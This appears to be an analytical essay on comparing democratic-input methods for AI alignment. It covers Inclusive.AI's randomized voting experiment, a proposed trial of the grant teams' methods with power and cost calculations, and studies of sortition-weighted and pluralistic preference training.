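For each statement, the researchers also measured each model's error for the demographic group whose approval rate it predicted worst. Even for the best model, this error averaged 21.7 percentage points, though chance probably accounts for a good part of it. One of the three consultations behind the figure had 6,066 votes on 1,020 statements, and the researchers hid 15% of the votes for testing, or less than one per statement on average. With so few votes, a group's "true" approval rate is very uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable than the size of the error, since all of them were tested on the same hidden votes. If the error really were that large, it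 would be alarming for a method like Collective Dialogues, which chooses answers by their support in the least favourable group.

Lequeu and colleagues found that a simplified version of the Remesh team's 2022 method gave the best compromise between accuracy and preserving group opinion. This is mildly encouraging for Collective Dialogues, whose software came from the same line of work. But they conclude that none of the models they tested is good enough yet for democratic use.

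These studies compared ways of predicting votes, not the grantees' complete methods. CoVal tested rubrics, Huang and colleagues compared a public constitution with a company's, and OpenAI's ranker applied the Model Spec. None of them tested two grantees' outputs against each other, and no later study seems to have done so. The closest attempt is still the Meaning Alignment Institute's comparison of its own process with Polis, but that comparison did not involve a model that used the results.

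## What experiment would have told the methods apart?

One of the ten teams, the University of Illinois's Inclusive.AI, ran an experiment that could trace a difference in results to a difference in method. It gave people the same topic and four options, and randomly assigned them to different ways of voting. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 177 participants in two rounds. The first round had 102 people from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States.

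Each session took about an hour and had three parts:

1. Participants started from a picture that the image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". A chatbot asked whether they would want it presented differently and helped them spell out what they expected.
2. They discussed the topic in an online forum with other people who had the same voting method.
3. They voted on what should happen to the model. The options were to leave it as it is, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific flags or tags to requests.

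About half of the participants used quadratic voting. The others used weighted ranking, in which people divide their tokens among the options and every token counts as one vote. In some groups everyone got the same number of tokens, and in others a fifth of the people held 80% of them. In a group of 25 with 2,500 tokens, five people would have 400 each and the other twenty would have 25 each. Under weighted ranking, each of the five has 16 times as many votes as each of the others. Under quadratic voting, 400 tokens on one option count as 20 votes and 25 tokens count as 5, so each of the five has only four times as many.

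### What the voting methods changed

The clearest effect on the vote concerned the option to use additional information about the user. This is the average share of tokens it received:

| | Global South | Blind people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal tokens | 16% (26 people) | 21% (20) |
| Quadratic voting, 80% of tokens to a fifth | 15% (24) | 21% (19) |
| Weighted ranking, equal tokens | 25% (27) | 18% (18) |
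| Weighted ranking, 80% of tokens to a fifth | 28% (25) | 28% (18) |

In the first round, this option's share of tokens was about 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. A test on all four options together found a significant effect of the voting method in that round (p = 0.02) but not in the second (p = 0.37). Token shares also mean slightly different things under the two rules, because people get more votes under quadratic voting if they spread their tokens. A hundred tokens on one option give 10 votes, but 25 on each of four options give 20 in total.

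It is unclear whether people were more satisfied with one voting method than with the other. Moats and Ganguly report that satisfaction with the voting techniques did not differ significantly between people with disabilities in the US and people from the Global South, but that compares populations. The journal article gives overall satisfaction only for all participants together, who on average rated the experience 6.23 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful. Even a direct comparison would often have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 points, because only 89 people used one method and 88 the other.

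The team did compare the methods on narrower questions. People who used quadratic voting rated it 0.39 points fairer on a five-point scale, but gave the process lower ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties. However, *Inclusive.AI*, the team's grant report (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues), lists 23 such ratings. If the voting method made no difference to any of them, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Four did, but none would remain significant after a simple correction for the number of tests.

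The evidence on how to distribute the tokens is stronger. People with equal tokens were less worried that the distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost one point out of five (p < 0.001). OpenAI's summary credits two features with making voting seem fairer, giving people an equal say and letting them express how strongly they feel. Inclusive.AI's data support the first much better than the second.

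Random assignment makes these results comparable across groups. Participants who trusted AI more also tended to find the voting method more relevant to its purpose, but random assignment should spread these people fairly evenly among the groups.

A shared survey question is not enough to tell the methods apart. Inclusive.AI asked almost the same three questions about its process as Collective Dialogues did, and 96% of its participants agreed at least somewhat that the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, compared with 87% for Collective Dialogues. But Inclusive.AI paid participants $40 for an hour, Collective Dialogues paid $12 to $15, and the two groups came from quite different populations, so the 9-point gap is not evidence that either process is more enjoyable.

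Inclusive.AI put everyone with the same voting method and token split in one forum, so one persuasive participant could have influenced the whole group. The 18 people in a group therefore can't be treated as independent tests of the voting method, and this problem would matter even more in a larger trial. To separate the method's effect from the effect of who happened to be in the forum, the team would have needed several forums for each method.

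### A trial of whole methods

An experiment on the ten teams' methods could use the same random assignment and compare what each method does to a chatbot's replies. It could work like this:

1. Recruit one pool of adults who agree to take part before they know which method they will get. A computer then assigns them at random.
2. Give every method the same questions and background material. One question could be how a chatbot should handle medical symptoms, and another how it should discuss politicians.
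3. Give every run the same budget, for example 150 hours of participants' time. Democratic Fine-Tuning could spend this on 600 interviews of 15 minutes, and Deliberation at Scale on hour-long calls with 150 people. Experts' fees and the cost of running language models need a common limit too.
4. Include a plain survey with the same budget. People write rules for the chatbot and rate each other's, and a fixed script lists the most popular ones.
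5. Give each output to the same base model, with instructions that the researchers wrote before seeing any of the outputs. One version of the model gets no output at all, which shows how it would have replied anyway.
6. Test the models on held-out prompts. People outside the teams write perhaps 200 user messages and keep them secret until every output is final.
7. Recruit raters from the same population who took part in none of the methods. Each reads ten replies from one version of the model, without knowing which method is behind them, and says whether they would support a chatbot that answers this way.
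8. Publish the main measure, the planned comparisons and the rules for excluding data before the first run.

The plain survey matters because most of these methods cost more than a questionnaire. Suppose raters support the chatbot without any guidance 77% of the time, the one based on the survey 78%, and the one based on a moral graph 79%. A company would have little reason to pay for either process on this measure, although 79% would look like a good result on its own.

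Outside raters are necessary because people can misjudge which method captures their views better. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI either in a written prompt or through choices. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the prompt did. But when asked which approach to use, participants often picked the less accurate one. People surveyed about their satisfaction with a moral graph or a voting platform could make the same mistake.

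The researchers should also report how many participants left each method early, since those people will have had less influence on the output.

The researchers could train outside facilitators from each team's process card and rotate them among the methods, so that the inventors' enthusiasm doesn't affect the results. This would also test the cards, since a card that confuses a competent outsider is missing something. OpenAI reported that public opinion sometimes changed from one day to the next, so every method should have a run in the same week. Otherwise one team might ask about medical advice just before a widely reported chatbot error and another just after it.

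Inclusive.AI's publications show why the last step is useful. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* mentions 235 users, while the grant report gives 183 participants and the journal article gives 177. There may be good reasons for each number, but a plan would have settled in advance whom to count.

The plan should also state the wording and direction of every scale. The journal article treats some negative coefficients as signs of a better process, which makes sense only if low numbers were good on those questions. One statement in the survey printed in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), a later Inclusive.AI study with 114 participants, calls the decision-making process "indecisive", where the grant report's version has "decisive".

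### How many raters and how many runs?

Suppose 78% of raters would support the chatbot based on one method and 83% would support the one based on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.78 \times 0.22}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}080$$

raters per method. The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The formula is slightly cautious because it uses the variation at 78% for both groups. Using 83% for the second group would give about 980.

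Ten methods make 45 pairs. If the researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they should expect about two false positives even if the methods are equally good. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26 and the required number of raters to about 2,300 per method.

These raters would show which outputs people prefer, but each output comes from one group of participants on one occasion. If the courtyard's residents held one evening of discussion and every tenant in the city then rated the resulting rule, the committee would know almost exactly how popular that rule is. It would still need to run the same method repeatedly to find out what other residents would produce on other evenings.

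The ten experiments offer little evidence on how much runs vary. The closest is the support of 75%, 81% and 78% for the three policies from Collective Dialogues, which has a standard deviation of 3 points. The topics differed as well, so runs on a single topic might vary less. But three figures are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true variation could also be much larger. If it is 3 points, the number of runs per method needed to detect a gap of 5 points is

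$$r = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 3^2}{5^2} \approx 5.6$$

or about six, however many raters there are. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, two runs would be enough. If it were 6 points, the researchers would need 23.

At roughly $10,000 a run, the cost of Collective Dialogues, sixty runs would take $600,000 of the programme's $1 million. But six runs are enough only if the raters add no error of their own, just as 1,080 raters are enough only if every run of a method would give the same result. With six runs and 1,080 raters per method, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 50%. To keep it at 80%, the researchers can trade runs against raters:

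| Runs per method | Raters per method | Cost of the runs for ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18,500 | $600,000 |
| 8 | 3,700 | $800,000 |
| 10 | 2,500 | $1,000,000 |
| 12 | 2,000 | $1,200,000 |

These figures are for one comparison chosen in advance. Correcting for all 45 pairs would require at least 13 runs of each method, so it would be better to choose a few comparisons beforehand.

The runs might well cost less than this. Konya and colleagues spent between $9,544 and $12,000 per run to recruit 1,500 to 1,600 people, but about 1,000 of them took part only in the final vote, which the trial's own raters would replace. If the cost is proportional to the number of people, a run without that vote would cost around $4,000, and a hundred runs would cost around $400,000. Paying 25,000 raters $15 an hour for ten minutes each would add about $62,500.

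These sums exclude salaries, software and the experts' time, which the grants also had to cover. Collective Dialogues took two weeks for one run, so ten in a row would have taken 20 weeks, but the teams had only 14 weeks for all their work. OpenAI could have afforded much of this trial in 2023, but only as a second stage, after the teams had finished building their methods.

### Which teams could take part?

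This trial could not include Ubuntu-AI, because no base model could use an arrangement for paying artists to write a reply about chest pain. A suitable experiment might offer artists different payment rules at random and compare their incomes a year later.

Rappler's in-person groups in the Philippines couldn't draw on a general online pool either. Moving them online and into English would remove the conditions the team wanted to study. But Rappler could run its own trial by randomly assigning Filipino participants to a human or an AI moderator. Recursive Public has a similar problem with its face-to-face meetings, and its repeated rounds need more time than a two-week run allows. Its online voting could enter the experiment, but the result wouldn't show how well the whole process works.

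Two more teams could take part with changes. Case Law for AI Policy needs legal experts, and a random draw from the public won't supply them, so the organisers would have to recruit them separately and count their fees. Inclusive.AI's voting methods would work with any pool, but the project aimed to reach people whom such pools tend to miss. The remaining five methods fit the design reasonably well: Collective Dialogues, Democratic Fine-Tuning, Aligned, Generative Social Choice and Deliberation at Scale.

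A cheaper version could compare two of these with the plain survey and look only for gaps of 10 points or more. Under the same assumptions, and allowing for the small number of runs, four runs and about 600 raters per method would be enough. The 12 runs would cost $120,000 at the full price of $10,000 each, a little more than one of the ten grants. This version would miss small advantages, but a company might not pay much extra for those.

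The cheaper version should keep random assignment, the shared question, the survey, the outside raters and the repeated runs. It could drop the second topic, although the result might then hold only for the first. Dropping the repeated runs would save the most money, but the researchers would then be comparing two particular documents instead of two methods.

### Changing one part at a time

Researchers can save even more by testing a single step of a process. To compare ways of aggregating opinions, for example, they can collect one set of answers and apply each method to it. Any difference in the results then comes from the method, since the people and their answers are the same.

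Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts, then trained seven models on the ratings, varying one choice at a time. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxic language about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote.

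The disagreement itself may not have helped. Each reply had about three raters, so keeping every rating also gave the models roughly three times as many examples as the majority vote did. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could train another model on a random sample of all the ratings, the same size as the majority-vote data.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, varied whose ratings a model learns from. Sortition means selecting people by a lottery that makes the group match the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries scored chatbots' replies. The researchers trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in several ways, including these:

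- The full version used the preferences of all 1,394 raters.
- The "hard panel" version used only 145 raters, drawn by a lottery with quotas for seven characteristics of the US population, such as age, religion and education.
- The "soft panel" version used everyone but gave each rater a weight equal to their chance of selection in that lottery. If the lottery would pick a retired widower 60% of the time and a young student 5% of the time, the widower's preferences count 12 times as much.

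If $L_i$ is the model's average error on rater $i$'s preferences, $\pi_i$ is the rater's chance of selection and $k$ is the size of the panel, the soft version minimises

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Sana and colleagues prove that this equals the average of the hard-panel objective over all the panels that the lottery might draw.

All versions had 3,538 training steps and answered the same 3,000 questions, 40 for each of 75 clauses from the public constitution in Huang and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers by how well they followed the clauses. It ranked the soft version above the full one 52.0% of the time and the hard version above the full one 61.8% of the time. It ranked the hard version above a model trained on data from 230 raters, whom PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the US, 57.6% of the time.

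This is much closer to a fair test than any comparison between two of the grant projects, since the starting model, the number of steps, the questions and the judge were all the same. But an AI judged the answers, and only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, although the quotas matched US demographics. The soft version also differed from the full one in two ways. It weighted people by their chance of selection, and it gave less influence to people who had rated many replies. The lead was just 2 points over an even split, so either change could be responsible.

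The hard panel's larger lead is more difficult to explain. If the soft version represents the average of all possible panels, it is odd that one panel did so much better. The panel supplied only a tenth as many preferences as the full version, so its model was trained on each one about 20 times rather than twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model with fewer steps and got the same ranking, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation. The lottery may have drawn an unusually good panel.

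The 95% confidence interval around the 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) can't rule this out. It reflects variation between questions but not between panels, because the researchers drew only one panel. Drawing five more from the same lottery would require more training but no new participants.
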